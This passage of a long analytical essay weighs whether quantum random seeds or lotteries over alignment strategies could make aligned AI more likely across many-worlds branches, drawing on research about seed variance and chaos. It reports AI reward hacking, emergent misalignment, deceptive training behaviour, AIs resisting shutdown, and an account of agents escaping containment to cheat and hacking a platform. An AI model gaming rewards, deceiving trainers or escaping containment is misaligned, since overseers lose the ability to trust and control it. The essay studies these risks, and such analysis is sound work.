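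The researchers made ten runs for each of eight training recipes, changing only the random seed within each recipe. The onset varied considerably. When they used five of the runs to estimate the median onset of the other five, the estimate was off by 24% on average. For a recipe that left the most hackable problems until last, it was off by 45%. The error was zero for one recipe in which each training step changed the model less, probably because none of its ten runs reached the onset before training ended.

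Chance matters in these experiments because a model has to stumble on a hack before training can reinforce it. Most runs used 256 attempts per step. A model that hacks once in 1,000 attempts has a 23% chance of producing a hack in the first step and will almost certainly produce one within 20 steps, so the seed affects when the first hack appears but not whether it does. Suppose instead that the model hacks once in 60,000 attempts. The average run had about 232 steps, or 59,000 attempts, so if the rate stayed constant, about 63% of runs would contain at least one hack. Training might reinforce the hack in those runs, but there would be no hack to reinforce in the other 37%.

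A seed that changes only when hacking starts can still decide the result if training stops at the right moment. If developers stop at the median onset, about half of the seeds give a model that has mostly turned to hacking, and the rest do not. But developers can often do more by changing the training recipe. Deng and colleagues used a simulation to choose better orders for the programming problems, and hacking then began 96.6% later on average in real training. Developers in every branch could make that improvement, whatever seed they drew.

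Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model to do something bad in a narrow area makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model much larger than the others discussed here, on good or bad advice about subjects such as car maintenance, using three seeds for each dataset. Only the bad advice led to broad misalignment, so the data mattered far more than the seed. Further training on just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by another dataset, which contained insecure code. A difference that begins with a seed could disappear in the same way if developers in all branches finish with similar training.

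*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) looked for training runs that learned a narrow dataset equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. A quantum seed would need to produce this kind of lucky run. The paper varied how fast the model learned at different points in training and found no strong example. The search covered only learning schedules for one dataset, so a search over many seeds might turn out differently.

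Models that learn to hack their rewards can also become misaligned more generally. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compares several ways of introducing a model to hacking before reinforcement learning, with four or five runs for each. One method fine-tuned the model on specially written documents, and others put instructions in its prompt. The misalignment scores of the document runs did not overlap with those of the prompt runs, though they did slightly when the researchers left out one of the tests. The seed evidently had some effect on the scores, but not enough to hide the effect of the method. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports less consistent results for open models, where only some of the runs that used documents had higher overall rates of misalignment.

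Seeds also affect milder preferences. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested five kinds of post-training on three models, each with three seeds, and scored how far the models agreed with a particular value. The typical spread between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. It was smallest with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A developer's choice of method can therefore affect how much the seed matters.

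### When a seed could decide alignment

Suppose a training method produces an aligned AI for a fraction r of possible seeds. If nothing else differs between branches, a fixed seed has a probability r of producing an aligned AI in every branch, while a quantum seed produces one in branches with a total weight of r. If r is 0 or 1, the quantum seed makes no difference.

Nobody has measured r for a powerful AI. In the experiments, the seed decided the outcome mainly when training brought a model close to a tipping point, as with the small Qwen model whose training data was 10% multiple-choice questions. When the data pushed strongly in one direction, as the good and bad advice did with GPT-4o, different seeds gave broadly the same result. This evidence supports quantum seeds only for training methods that leave the outcome open, and gives no reason to think a new seed would fix a method that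 reliably produces misaligned AI.

Developers can also see many differences between seeds before release. If they can detect reward hacking, they can train several models and keep the best one, which helps in every branch and doesn't depend on many-worlds. Pre-training several models is expensive, however. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each of ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of computing on one A100, a powerful AI chip. A reinforcement-learning run with the larger model in *SimHack* took about 49 hours. A quantum seed would be most useful against misalignment that developers cannot detect, because they could not choose the better model themselves. None of these experiments shows how often a new seed would prevent that kind of misalignment.

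It is also unclear how far the results apply to the most capable models. Larger models depended less on the seed in some of these experiments, but the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's outcome still varied by seed when the training data gave it less help, so larger models may have tipping points on harder tasks. In the jailbreak experiments, the effect of the pre-training run was only slightly smaller at 1 billion parameters than at 150 million. Deng and colleagues also predicted fairly well, from runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which recipes would make a 4-billion-parameter model hack sooner. Leading AI systems go through far more reinforcement learning than any of these models. That gives a lucky or unlucky answer more chances to change the course of training, but it also gives the rewards more time to push every seed toward the same behavior.

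## How much outcomes already differ between branches

A quantum draw adds little if AI development would differ between branches anyway. Branches split all the time without a QRNG, and some of the microscopic differences between them grow large enough for people to see. How much a draw adds therefore depends largely on how quickly these differences affect the people and machines that determine whether an AI is aligned.

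### Molecules, air and weather

In quantum mechanics no object has both an exact position and an exact velocity, so there is always some uncertainty about where one moving ball will strike another. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, estimated how this uncertainty grows in a crowd of colliding balls. After n collisions it is

Δb × (1 + 2l/r)ⁿ

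where Δb is the uncertainty at the first collision, r is the radius of a ball and l is the distance a ball travels between collisions. For billiard balls with a radius of 2.9 cm that travel a meter between collisions, Δb is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ meters, much less than the width of a proton. But each collision multiplies the uncertainty by about 70, and after eight collisions it is as large as the ball's radius. From then on, the ball hits different balls in different branches. Bumper cars would need about 25 collisions.

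Molecular collisions differ between branches with hardly any amplification. For a nitrogen molecule in air, Δb is already about 18 times the molecule's radius, so even its next collision differs. In water at body temperature, a single collision provides enough amplification. Thermal noise, the random jostling of molecules, therefore differs between branches almost immediately in air and living tissue.

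Thermal noise is much too weak to move a leaf, but turbulent air can amplify it. *Beyond chaos* (Eyink and Goldenfeld, 2025) describes how this would happen in two bodies of air that start out the same. The jostling of molecules makes the two flows differ very slightly. Chaotic motion then enlarges the difference until the smallest eddies in one flow no longer resemble those in the other. Those eddies disturb slightly larger ones, which disturb larger ones still. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that such a process takes a limited time, however small the initial disturbance.

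Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, tested this in a simplified model of turbulence with thermal noise as the only disturbance. With values typical of the lowest kilometer of the atmosphere, their formula for the time the noise takes to randomize eddies ℓ meters across comes to about

10 × ℓ^(2/3) seconds

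This is about two seconds for an eddy the size of a coffee mug and 17 minutes for one a kilometer wide. Computers cannot yet simulate air this turbulent, and Eyink and Goldenfeld write that laboratory experiments have not shown the effect directly.

Whole weather systems take longer to diverge. In the physics-based models that Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) examine in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, very small differences in the starting conditions grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. AI weather models did not show this rapid growth. The researchers found that this was because the training data leaves out small and fast motions, not because small disturbances matter less than meteorologists thought. When they ran a version of the AI model Pangu-Weather that predicts one hour ahead at a time instead of 24, small differences grew much faster, and its forecasts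 were useful for only 2 days instead of 9.3.

Meteorologists have traditionally put the limit of useful forecasts at about two weeks, but *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that forecasts of past weather stayed accurate for at least 33 days after machine learning improved their starting conditions. Even if the true limit is two or three times longer, branches that split today will have unrelated day-to-day weather within a few months. One commenter on Sempere's post expected slower divergence, with quantum effects on the weather probably still small after a year.

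### Nerve cells, decisions and births

Albrecht and Phillips also traced an ordinary coin toss back to quantum noise. Nerve cells send signals by opening and closing protein channels, and *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* explains that thermal agitation makes these channels switch at random. As a result, the timing of a signal to the hand varies by about a millisecond. Albrecht and Phillips assumed a coin 1 cm wide, a hand moving upward at 5 meters per second and a flip that adds another 5 meters per second. Timing errors at the toss and the catch change the coin's flight time by about 0.7 milliseconds and its rotation by about half a turn, which is enough to make the result depend entirely on the noise.

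With these numbers, the coin would have to spin more than 600 times a second, far faster than anyone tosses a coin. At 40 turns a second, the same timing error would change the coin's rotation by only about 0.03 of a turn. Albrecht and Phillips acknowledge that they probably left out significant factors, and they offer the calculation only as a plausibility argument. Variation in the force of the thumb might add enough uncertainty to make the result random, but a practiced tosser could probably get the same result in most branches that split a second before the toss.

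Albrecht and Phillips conclude from examples like these that every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin. The physicist Sean Carroll suggested a bet on the millionth digit of pi as a counterexample. They answered that such a bet is fair only because nobody picks the digit with its value in mind, and that the pick depends on quantum noise in someone's neurons or in a device such as a roulette wheel. This may explain why bets on pi work, but the millionth digit is still the same in every branch, and so is the answer to whether a given alignment method works.

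Simulations suggest that noise spreads quickly through a brain. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) simulated a network of 31,346 neurons from a rat's cortex and ran it twice from the same state with different random noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as in unrelated runs. When both runs had the same noise, a single extra signal from one neuron was enough to make the network's later activity completely different. In *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, which simulates 3.5 million neurons, one extra signal affected every area in less than 50 milliseconds.

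But different signals do not necessarily lead to different behavior. When Nolte and colleagues gave their network weak sensory input, the input briefly overcame the chaos and neurons responded with reliable timing. Jedlicka (2017), in *Revisiting the Quantum Brain Hypothesis*, quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett as saying that most biologists think quantum effects cancel out in the brain. Even the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a critic of quantum theories of the brain, conceded that chaos might amplify quantum fluctuations until they affect choices. Jedlicka thinks this is plausible but says direct experimental evidence is missing. A laboratory director with strong reasons to release a model will probably release it in nearly all the branches that split off on the morning of the decision, while a director who is torn might release it in only some of them.

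Births are a slower but more dependable source of variety. Millions of sperm compete at conception, each carrying a different mix of the father's genes, and a slight difference in timing or movement can change which one fertilizes the egg. Branches that split today should therefore soon have different newborns, even in families whose lives have hardly changed. But most of those children will be too young to work on AI for about 20 years.

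### Noise inside computers

Engineers design computers to suppress noise. A LessWrong commenter gave a hypothetical example in which each bit has a 10⁻¹² chance of flipping and error correction ensures that a calculation fails only if 200 bits flip together, so the chance of failure is 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰. At 10²² operations a second, roughly the commenter's estimate for all the world's computers, one failure would happen about every 10²³⁷⁰ years. Albrecht and Phillips describe a computer designed to keep quantum noise out of its calculations, but they point out that the noise still enters when someone sets up the initial state.

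Operating systems collect random bits from the timing of events such as network traffic, and many processors contain a circuit that generates random bits from electrical noise. A program that gets its seed from either source probably already receives different seeds in different branches. Developers can prevent this by writing a fixed seed into their code, but the order of additions may still vary.

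This order matters because computers round their results. A computer that keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. Real computers keep more digits, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that higher precision reduces the differences but doesn't guarantee identical results.

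GPUs, the chips that run large AI models, add many numbers in parallel. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that when a company's servers process several users' requests together, the number of requests in the batch affects how a GPU divides up its sums. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how many other people are using the service. This usually makes no visible difference, but when two words are almost equally likely to come next, it can change which one the model picks. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the rest of the answer can then diverge. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested this with thousands of answers from OpenAI's models, using fixed seeds, and found divergences at only a small number of positions.

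These studies compare repeated runs in a single world, and two runs can differ for reasons that are the same in every branch. But batch size depends on exactly when people send their messages, and noise in their nerve cells shifts the timing by at least a few milliseconds. A busy chatbot will therefore probably give some users different answers in branches that split only minutes earlier.

Developers have more control over training. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), repeated calculations on one GPU typically give identical results, although different types of GPU may give different results. A developer who fixed the seed, the hardware and the order of additions could train exactly the same model in nearly all branches. This is hard with thousands of chips, because some may fail or finish late. Kwok and colleagues list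 hardware variation among the ordinary sources of noise in training. Altering one weight at the start was enough to make their networks diverge, so an early rounding difference could plausibly do the same.

### Whether some branch survives anyway

A commenter argued that, with so many branches, humanity would very probably survive in some of them even without quantum draws. Sempere first replied that natural branches are highly correlated and that less likely branches tend to be stranger. Sempere's example was a branch in which the first few researchers who work out how to build a dangerous AI all die of aneurysms, until the world notices and sets up a government to stop the research. The commenter's argument was partly why Sempere later lost some enthusiasm for quantum draws.

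Another commenter thought that branches would differ even without such unusual luck. If people are unsure enough about a decision to consider a quantum draw, they should choose each way in some normal-looking branches without one. Sempere answered that a quantum event would still have to influence the choice, and that this is less likely the less time there is between the branches splitting and the decision. The research on neurons is consistent with either view, since it shows that noise spreads within milliseconds but not how often it changes someone's mind.

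The success weight, W, is a more informative test of a quantum draw than whether there are any survivors. The existence of survivors is a poor test because they may exist only in freak branches, such as the one with the aneurysms, which have almost no weight.

A commenter on Sempere's post gave an example with deliberately unrealistic numbers. Investing in an AI company either creates a 98% risk of catastrophe or removes an existing 98% risk, and nobody knows which. If the funder makes the same choice in every branch and the remaining risk depends on quantum luck, W is either 0.02 or 1, with even odds. If the funder tosses a fair quantum coin, W is 0.51 either way. The coin therefore raises the worst possible W from 0.02 to 0.51, although someone who asks only whether any branch survives will see no benefit, because some branches survive in every case. Natural noise could achieve the same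 result only if it already led the funder to invest in about half of the branches by weight.

### How many bits from success?

In 2024, Soares and several critics argued on LessWrong about how much quantum luck could change the final outcome. They measured luck in bits, one for each fair quantum coin that would have to land right. Soares's benchmark was 75 bits, or a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵. He thought survivors could barely buy a star at that weight.

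Soares's answer depended on when the branches split. For people who can already hear an AI's self-replicating factories approaching, he thought 75 bits would very probably not be enough. For branches that split in 2024, his best guess was that success would also take more than 75 bits if humanity's position was as bad as it looked to him, but he was unsure and open to persuasion. For branches that split 50 years earlier, he thought 75 bits would very likely be enough, because different people would have been born. He did not know when it becomes too late for luck to help, but suggested that it might be weeks, months or years before the end, not decades.

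Matolcsi thought the world was too chaotic for this to be true even over five years. For example, a nuclear attack on Taiwan could halt chip development, or an important researcher could fall ill or a scandal could end their career. Matolcsi also thought it conflicted with Soares's choice of work. Quantum noise helped determine that Soares was born instead of a less capable sibling. If all the noise of the past 50 years could change the chance of success by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, Soares's whole career could not change it by more, and he would do more good by buying bed nets to prevent malaria.

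Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, turned this into a numerical bound. Greenblatt supposed that Soares was 35 and that, if he had never existed, the probability of an AI takeover would be higher by 1 in 10 billion. Greenblatt thought a much smaller effect would be surprising and might be a reason to do something else. About one bit of quantum randomness 35 years ago could have determined whether Soares, or someone equally useful, was born. One bit could therefore reduce the risk by at least 10⁻¹⁰, about 4 trillion times as much as 2⁻⁷⁵. Seventy-five bits should be able to reduce it by more.

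For branches that split only ten years before, Greenblatt imagined using about ten bits to give Soares one more week of work, perhaps by sparing him an illness. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so the risk would fall by about 1 in 10 trillion. About a thousandth of the branches would have all ten bits right, so W would rise by about 10⁻¹⁶. This is still almost 4 million times 2⁻⁷⁵.

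Greenblatt acknowledged that the argument mixes quantum uncertainty with logical uncertainty, which limits what it can prove. The 1 in 10 billion is a change in p, the average of W over every situation humanity might be in. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the outcome is close, and that Soares's work adds 1 in 10 million to W if it is and nothing otherwise. The average gain is then 1 in 10 billion, yet W could be 2⁻⁷⁵ or less in the other 99.9% of cases. Soares similarly replied that his estimate concerned situations in which humanity is doomed, while his reason for working on AI safety came from those in which his choices make a difference.

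Greenblatt's bound therefore shows that someone who thinks their work is worthwhile cannot be certain that luck is irrelevant, but it does not show that W is high in the cases where people would need rescuing. Greenblatt also conceded that one surviving branch in 10 billion would be in a weak position to trade.

### When a quantum draw adds weight

A QRNG can add far more than these amounts because developers can choose the odds. Suppose that the preferred strategy fails and an alternative would succeed. Without a draw, natural noise leads developers to choose the alternative in branches with a total weight of s. If they agree to hold a draw whenever they would otherwise follow the preferred strategy, and switch with the reserve probability q, the successful weight becomes

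s + q(1 − s)

If s is one in a million and q is 0.05, the draw raises W from one in a million to about 0.05. If the decision is already close enough that s is 0.4, the same draw raises W only from 0.4 to 0.43.

The result also depends on whether the draw replaces the original decision. If it does, the successful weight is q, and W falls from 0.4 to 0.05. A lottery with a small reserve probability would then make branches more alike than an ordinary close vote would. Developers can avoid this by voting first and drawing only if the preferred strategy wins.

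Nobody has measured s for any real decision, but it should be smallest when people agree strongly and decide soon after the branches split. If AI laboratories would almost never all stop work voluntarily, then nearly all the weight that the May 2025 post's lottery gives to stopping would be new, provided that the laboratories obeyed the result. A draw about something that will matter only in 30 years adds less variety, because different people will be making the decisions by then.

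A quantum training seed makes the biggest difference in a run that developers have made exactly repeatable, where every branch would otherwise produce the same model. In a run with ordinary hardware noise, branches that split before training begins will probably produce different models anyway. If some of those models are aligned and others are not, most of that variation in outcomes will exist without a quantum seed.

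## Randomizing strategic choices

Using quantum random numbers to choose between strategies can change the training method, its funding or whether the developer trains the AI at all. This makes it more likely to affect whether the AI ends up aligned than a quantum seed, which leaves the training method unchanged. It can also have a greater downside, because developers usually have reasons to prefer one strategy and the draw may pick another, whereas they seldom have a reason to prefer a particular seed.

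### A model of the lottery

Suppose developers list several strategies and let a QRNG choose among them. Let Sᵢ be 1 if strategy i leads to aligned AI and 0 if it does not. These values are logical facts, the same in every branch, and nobody knows them in advance. If the lottery selects strategy i in branches with a total weight of qᵢ, and these weights add up to 1, the success weight is

W = q₁S₁ + q₂S₂ + … + qₙSₙ

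Let pᵢ be the probability that strategy i works, given what the developers know. The average of W is then

E[W] = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

This is a weighted average of the individual probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Developers who care only about the average should follow the most promising strategy in every branch. A lottery can instead raise the chance that W is above zero. If everyone follows one strategy, this is the chance that that strategy works. With a lottery, it is the chance that at least one strategy on the list works, because a strategy that works will succeed in the branches where people draw it.

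The simplest example is in Sempere's post on Measure is unceasing, where splitting the timeline raises the chance that at least one branch survives from 50% to 75%. In the model, a fair quantum coin chooses between two strategies that each have an independent 50% chance of working. Both work with 25% probability (W = 1), only one works with 50% probability (W = 0.5), and neither works with 25% probability (W = 0). The average W is still 0.5, but the chance that every branch succeeds falls from 50% to 25%.

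Sempere had in mind splitting the timeline many times. In the model, more draws help only if they bring in new strategies. If ten independent strategies each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 99.9%. Tossing a coin ten times to choose between the same two strategies still leaves a 25% chance of failing in every branch.

One commenter on the post suggested that variety could also raise the average. If saving the world takes 500 units of progress, a 1% chance of 501 units is better than a guaranteed 409. This is true, but developers who believe these numbers should follow the risky plan in every branch, since the safe plan has no chance of working, and they don't need a quantum draw to do that.

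### Two numbers and their prime factors

Another commenter doubted that the idea was consistent, arguing that in a quantum world an outcome either depends on quantum events, so some branches survive anyway, or is already settled, so splitting cannot help. Sempere replied that people may not know how a settled outcome will turn out. The commenter then constructed an example of such a case.

In one thought experiment, A and B are fixed numbers, each a million bits long, such as the opening digits of pi and e. Someone tosses a quantum coin. On heads, they destroy humanity if A is the product of exactly two primes, and on tails, they destroy humanity if B is. The answer for each number is the same in every branch, but nobody can work it out until much later. The commenter leaned toward agreeing that humanity is more likely to survive in at least one branch with the coin than if everything depends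 on A.

If each number has an independent probability r of being such a product, the coin reduces the chance that nobody survives in any branch from r to r². For a random number close to N, r is roughly ln(ln N)/ln N, or about 1 in 50,000 for a million-bit number, so the coin reduces this chance to about 1 in 2.5 billion. But it also nearly doubles the chance that humanity dies in at least some branches, to about 1 in 25,000, and it does not change the average weight of the surviving branches.

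### More certain survival and more certain catastrophe

The same trade-off appears in the example in which accelerating AI either creates a 98% risk of catastrophe or removes one. According to the original calculation, using a quantum coin increases the chance that at least 40% of future worlds survive, from 50% to 100%, but also increases the chance that at least 40% suffer a catastrophe, from 48% to 99%. The second pair of figures is slightly wrong. The correct values depend on whether the 98% is quantum uncertainty, in which case 2% of the endangered branches escape, or logical uncertainty, in which case either all of them escape or none do.

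| Outcome, measured by branch weight | Same choice in every branch | Quantum coin |
|---|---|---|
| At least 40% survive, if the 98% is quantum | 50% | 100% |
| At least 40% suffer catastrophe, if the 98% is quantum | 50% | 100% |
| At least 40% survive, if the 98% is logical | 51% | 100% |
| At least 40% suffer catastrophe, if the 98% is logical | 49% | 98% |

The average weight of catastrophe is 49% in every case. The coin replaces a gamble on the whole future with a near-certain mixture of good and bad futures. Whether that is better depends on how people value such mixtures.

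### A small chance of trying something else

Most strategic choices are less evenly balanced. Suppose developers give their preferred strategy a 50% chance of working and an alternative only 10%, and consider the two independent. They hold a quantum lottery that selects the alternative with a reserve probability, q, of 0.001. There are four possibilities:

| Strategies that work | Probability | W without the lottery | W with the lottery |
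|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Only the preferred one | 45% | 1 | 0.999 |
| Only the alternative | 5% | 0 | 0.001 |
| Neither | 45% | 0 | 0 |

The average of W falls from 0.5 to 0.4996, while the chance that some aligned branches exist rises from 50% to 55%.

The loss is q times the difference between the two probabilities, so it shrinks with q, but the gain of 5 percentage points does not depend on q. Developers could set q to one in a billion and get the same gain with almost no loss. However, if only the alternative worked, the aligned branches would have a total weight of one in a billion. The choice of q therefore depends on what branches with so little weight can get by trading with misaligned AIs in other branches.

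With ten alternatives in the lottery, each with a weight of 0.001 and an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that some branches are aligned rises to 83%, and the average of W falls by only 0.004. But it is hard to find ten strategies whose chances of working are independent.

### Strategies that fail for the same reason

The gain from an alternative equals the chance that the preferred strategy fails, multiplied by the chance that the alternative works when the preferred strategy fails. If the alternative can work only where the preferred strategy would also work, the gain is zero and the developers still lose the 0.0004. If it works only where the preferred strategy fails, the gain is 10 points. The ten trolleys in *Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio* are the ideal case, because button B is certain to stop exactly one of them.

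Real strategies probably share some obstacles. For example, there might be a 40% chance that any sufficiently capable AI learns early in training to fake good behavior, which would defeat both strategies. To keep their overall chances at 50% and 10%, the preferred strategy would need a 5/6 chance of working when the obstacle is absent, and the alternative a 1/6 chance. The chance that only the alternative works would then be 0.6 × 1/6 × 1/6, or 1.7%, compared with 5% if the strategies were independent, so the shared obstacle would remove two thirds of the gain.

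In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that could make a method fail, such as AIs that deceive their trainers early on, or answers that are as hard to check as to produce. They judged the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, to be vulnerable to five of the seven. They judged two related methods, one that uses ratings from another AI and one in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, to be vulnerable to the same five and also to collusion between AIs. A lottery among these three methods would therefore add little protection, because the same five conditions could make any of them fail.

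Other methods differ more. Scientist AI, proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would explain observations and answer questions but not pursue goals. Dung and Mai thought it avoided four of the five weaknesses of human feedback and were unsure about the fifth, extreme or sudden jumps in capability. They also rated iterated amplification well. In this method, a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, and the combined result trains a stronger one. Their table lists only two weaknesses for it, but their text adds that it may be prone to deception and collusion. They describe their analysis as highly exploratory. A shared weakness also makes methods more likely to fail together, but not certain to.

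The main problem with both methods is that an AI trained in either way would probably be less capable than its competitors for the foreseeable future, so companies have little reason to build one. A lottery could help, because when q is 0.001 a company accepts only a thousandth of this disadvantage on average. But in the branches that draw the alternative, the company bears all of it.

When strategies are compatible, developers can do better by combining them than by choosing one at random. Dung and Mai consider ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing, where any one that works is enough to prevent disaster. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together in only one case in 10 billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the risk remains 10%. A combination that works protects every branch, whereas a lottery protects only the branches that draw a working strategy.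 If two independent strategies each have a 50% chance of working, combining them raises the average of W to 0.75, while a coin toss between them leaves it at 0.5.

A quantum lottery therefore makes sense mainly for choices that exclude each other. Developers can train a model on human feedback and also study its internal workings, but they can't both pause and continue, and Scientist AI needs a different kind of training from the start. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve to switch to if, for example, AIs begin to resist being shut down. Reserve methods are better than a lottery whenever developers can recognize a failure in time, since people in every branch can then switch, so the lottery is for failures that developers would notice too late.

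### If some branches would try the alternative anyway

The rise from 50% to 55% also assumes that nobody would try the alternative without the lottery. If natural quantum noise already leads people to try it in branches with a total weight of s, the chance that some branches are aligned is 55% before any draw, however small s is. The lottery then only increases that total weight, to at most 0.051 if s is 0.05.

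The lottery raises the chance that W is at least 0.001 from 50% to 55%, provided that s is below 0.001. *Everett Insurance as a Misalignment Backup* raises the concern that we might reach a point where every possible future leads to misaligned AI unless someone adds variety artificially. For trade, it is almost as bad if nearly every branch leads to misaligned AI.

Developers can sometimes get variety without a QRNG by choosing a plan whose success depends on quantum events. A LessWrong post compares a plan that works if a certain theorem is true with a plan that works if somebody has a clever idea, and gives each a 70% chance. The post favors the second plan because someone will probably have the idea in some branches, while the theorem is true in all of them or in none. In the model, Sᵢ for the second plan could be a fraction such as 0.7. Part of the uncertainty about the idea may still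 be logical, though, because if no such idea exists, nobody will have it in any branch.

### Which choices are large enough

In replies to readers, Sempere described misaligned AI as an attractor state, an outcome that many different histories lead to. Small differences between these histories disappear over time. A slightly worse result in one school exam rarely affects any later decision, and it is hard to see how a few random changes could have prevented the Industrial Revolution. On this view, a quantum draw has to change something big to affect the outcome. Sempere's post suggests that a draw could have decided whether Elon Musk sold $10 billion of stock, a question Musk put to Twitter users. Sempere did not expect this sale by itself to affect extinction risk.

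Funding is the easiest large choice to randomize, since a funder can act alone, but its effect on alignment is indirect. In the model, a grant matters only if it changes which strategy the leading developers end up using, or makes a strategy work that would otherwise have failed. If other funders support a project in the branches where it loses the draw, those branches will soon resemble the ones where it won.

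The choice of training method affects the AI directly. It fits the model most closely, because a method's weaknesses are much the same in every branch, but different methods can have different weaknesses. The random draw has to happen before a company has spent most of its computing budget on one approach.

A random draw over whether to release a finished model comes late, because training has already determined the model's goals. A misaligned model can also do damage inside the company without being released. Martin recounts in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that in the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their tasks and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Holding a model back could still help if the company used the delay to find a fault, or if harm would come only from giving millions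 of people access.

Pausing development has the largest potential effect, but people disagree about whether that effect would be good or bad. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum reports weighing the arguments at length and still not knowing whether a pause would raise or lower the risk of extinction. Choosing at random would lose little in such a case, but a pause depends more than the other choices on what everyone else does.

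### Rivals who do not draw

Suppose one company's random draw selects a pause, while its main rival carries on with a similar training method. The rival builds the powerful AI, perhaps a few months later. Whether that AI is aligned depends on whether the method works, just as it would have if the first company hadn't paused. The pause succeeds only if the preferred strategy would have succeeded too, so randomizing gains nothing.

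A shared random number, as in the May 2025 proposal for the whole field, would make both companies pause in the same branches, but only if the rival agreed to take part. A company with a long lead is in a better position because it can use a different method without immediately losing control of the outcome.

AI companies are unwilling to stop alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools for slowing the whole field. That September, the heads of several rival companies called for slower development. Martin regards their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not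 take advantage. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists further obstacles, including the pursuit of profit and a White House that does not want to lose the American lead over China.

A shared lottery needs most of the tools that the employees asked for, since each participant must be able to check that the others have stopped. Once such tools exist, companies and governments can also use them to slow development in every branch. The lottery would then be useful mainly for measures so drastic that people would agree to them only if the chance of having to carry them out were small.

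### Obeying an unwelcome draw

The closest thing to a test of whether a company would obey an unwelcome draw is Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause development if it could not implement the required safeguards before its models reached the next level of capability. The company removed this promise in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company reasoned that it would fall behind while less responsible developers took the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

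Anthropic gave up this promise before it had to pause. Williams and Freund had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. They also note that the promise was always conditional, because an escape clause allowed weaker safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. A lottery with such a clause would rarely bind a company, since its competitors would still be racing in most branches where it drew a pause.

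A random number is also a weaker reason to stop than a dangerous model. Managers who pause because of a safety test can cite the test. A quantum draw doesn't change the arguments for or against continuing, so managers would still believe that continuing is the better plan. They would also have to tell investors that the company gave up its lead because of a random draw. Williams and Freund argue that a pause for safety reasons could have moved others to act by showing that the company took the danger seriously. A pause known to be random would be much weaker evidence of the company's concern.

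A lottery is easier to enforce than a capability threshold in one respect. Nobody can argue about whether a published random number is above 0.999, so a company that ignored the result would have to do so openly. Anthropic (2026) found its capability thresholds far more ambiguous than expected, because tests often could not establish whether a model had passed one. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic's old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold.

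People follow coin tosses only some of the time. The economist Steven Levitt set up a website where people could toss a virtual coin to help them make decisions ranging from hair color to divorce. According to NBER's *To Change, or Not to Change?*, users tossed more than 20,000 coins in a year, and those who got heads, which meant change, were 25% more likely to make the change than those who got tails. If, for example, 40% of people who got tails changed anyway, then 50% of those who got heads did, and the toss changed the outcome for only one person in ten. The users were volunteers who were already undecided and, unlike many company executives, did not have to answer to shareholders.

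*Heads or Tails* (Levitt 2021) reports that people whose coin toss favored making an important change were happier six months later than those whose toss favored keeping things as they were. The participants may have been too attached to the status quo. If AI companies have the same bias, the alternative in a lottery could be better than they think, and they would lose less by randomizing than they estimate.

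Doubt about whether a company will obey the random draw is modeled in the same way as doubt about a strategy. The company's owners, contracts and habits are nearly the same in all the branches that draw the alternative, so it may obey in almost all of them or almost none. Someone who gives it a 20% chance of obeying should therefore not assume that it obeys in 20% of those branches. In the running example, this doubt reduces the gain from 5 percentage points to 1. If the company instead obeyed in exactly 20% of those branches, the gain would still be 5 points, but the weight of the aligned branches would fall from 0.001 to 0.0002.

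Developers and funders can improve these odds by giving up control before the draw. A funder could place money with a trustee who must pay whichever organization the quantum number selects, or use one of the automatic blockchain contracts that Sempere wanted to connect to a QRNG. A company could assign a separate team and computing budget to the alternative in advance, though it could later take them back. A pause is much harder to make automatic because the people who would have to stop work control the computers.

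## Whether aligned branches could and would pay

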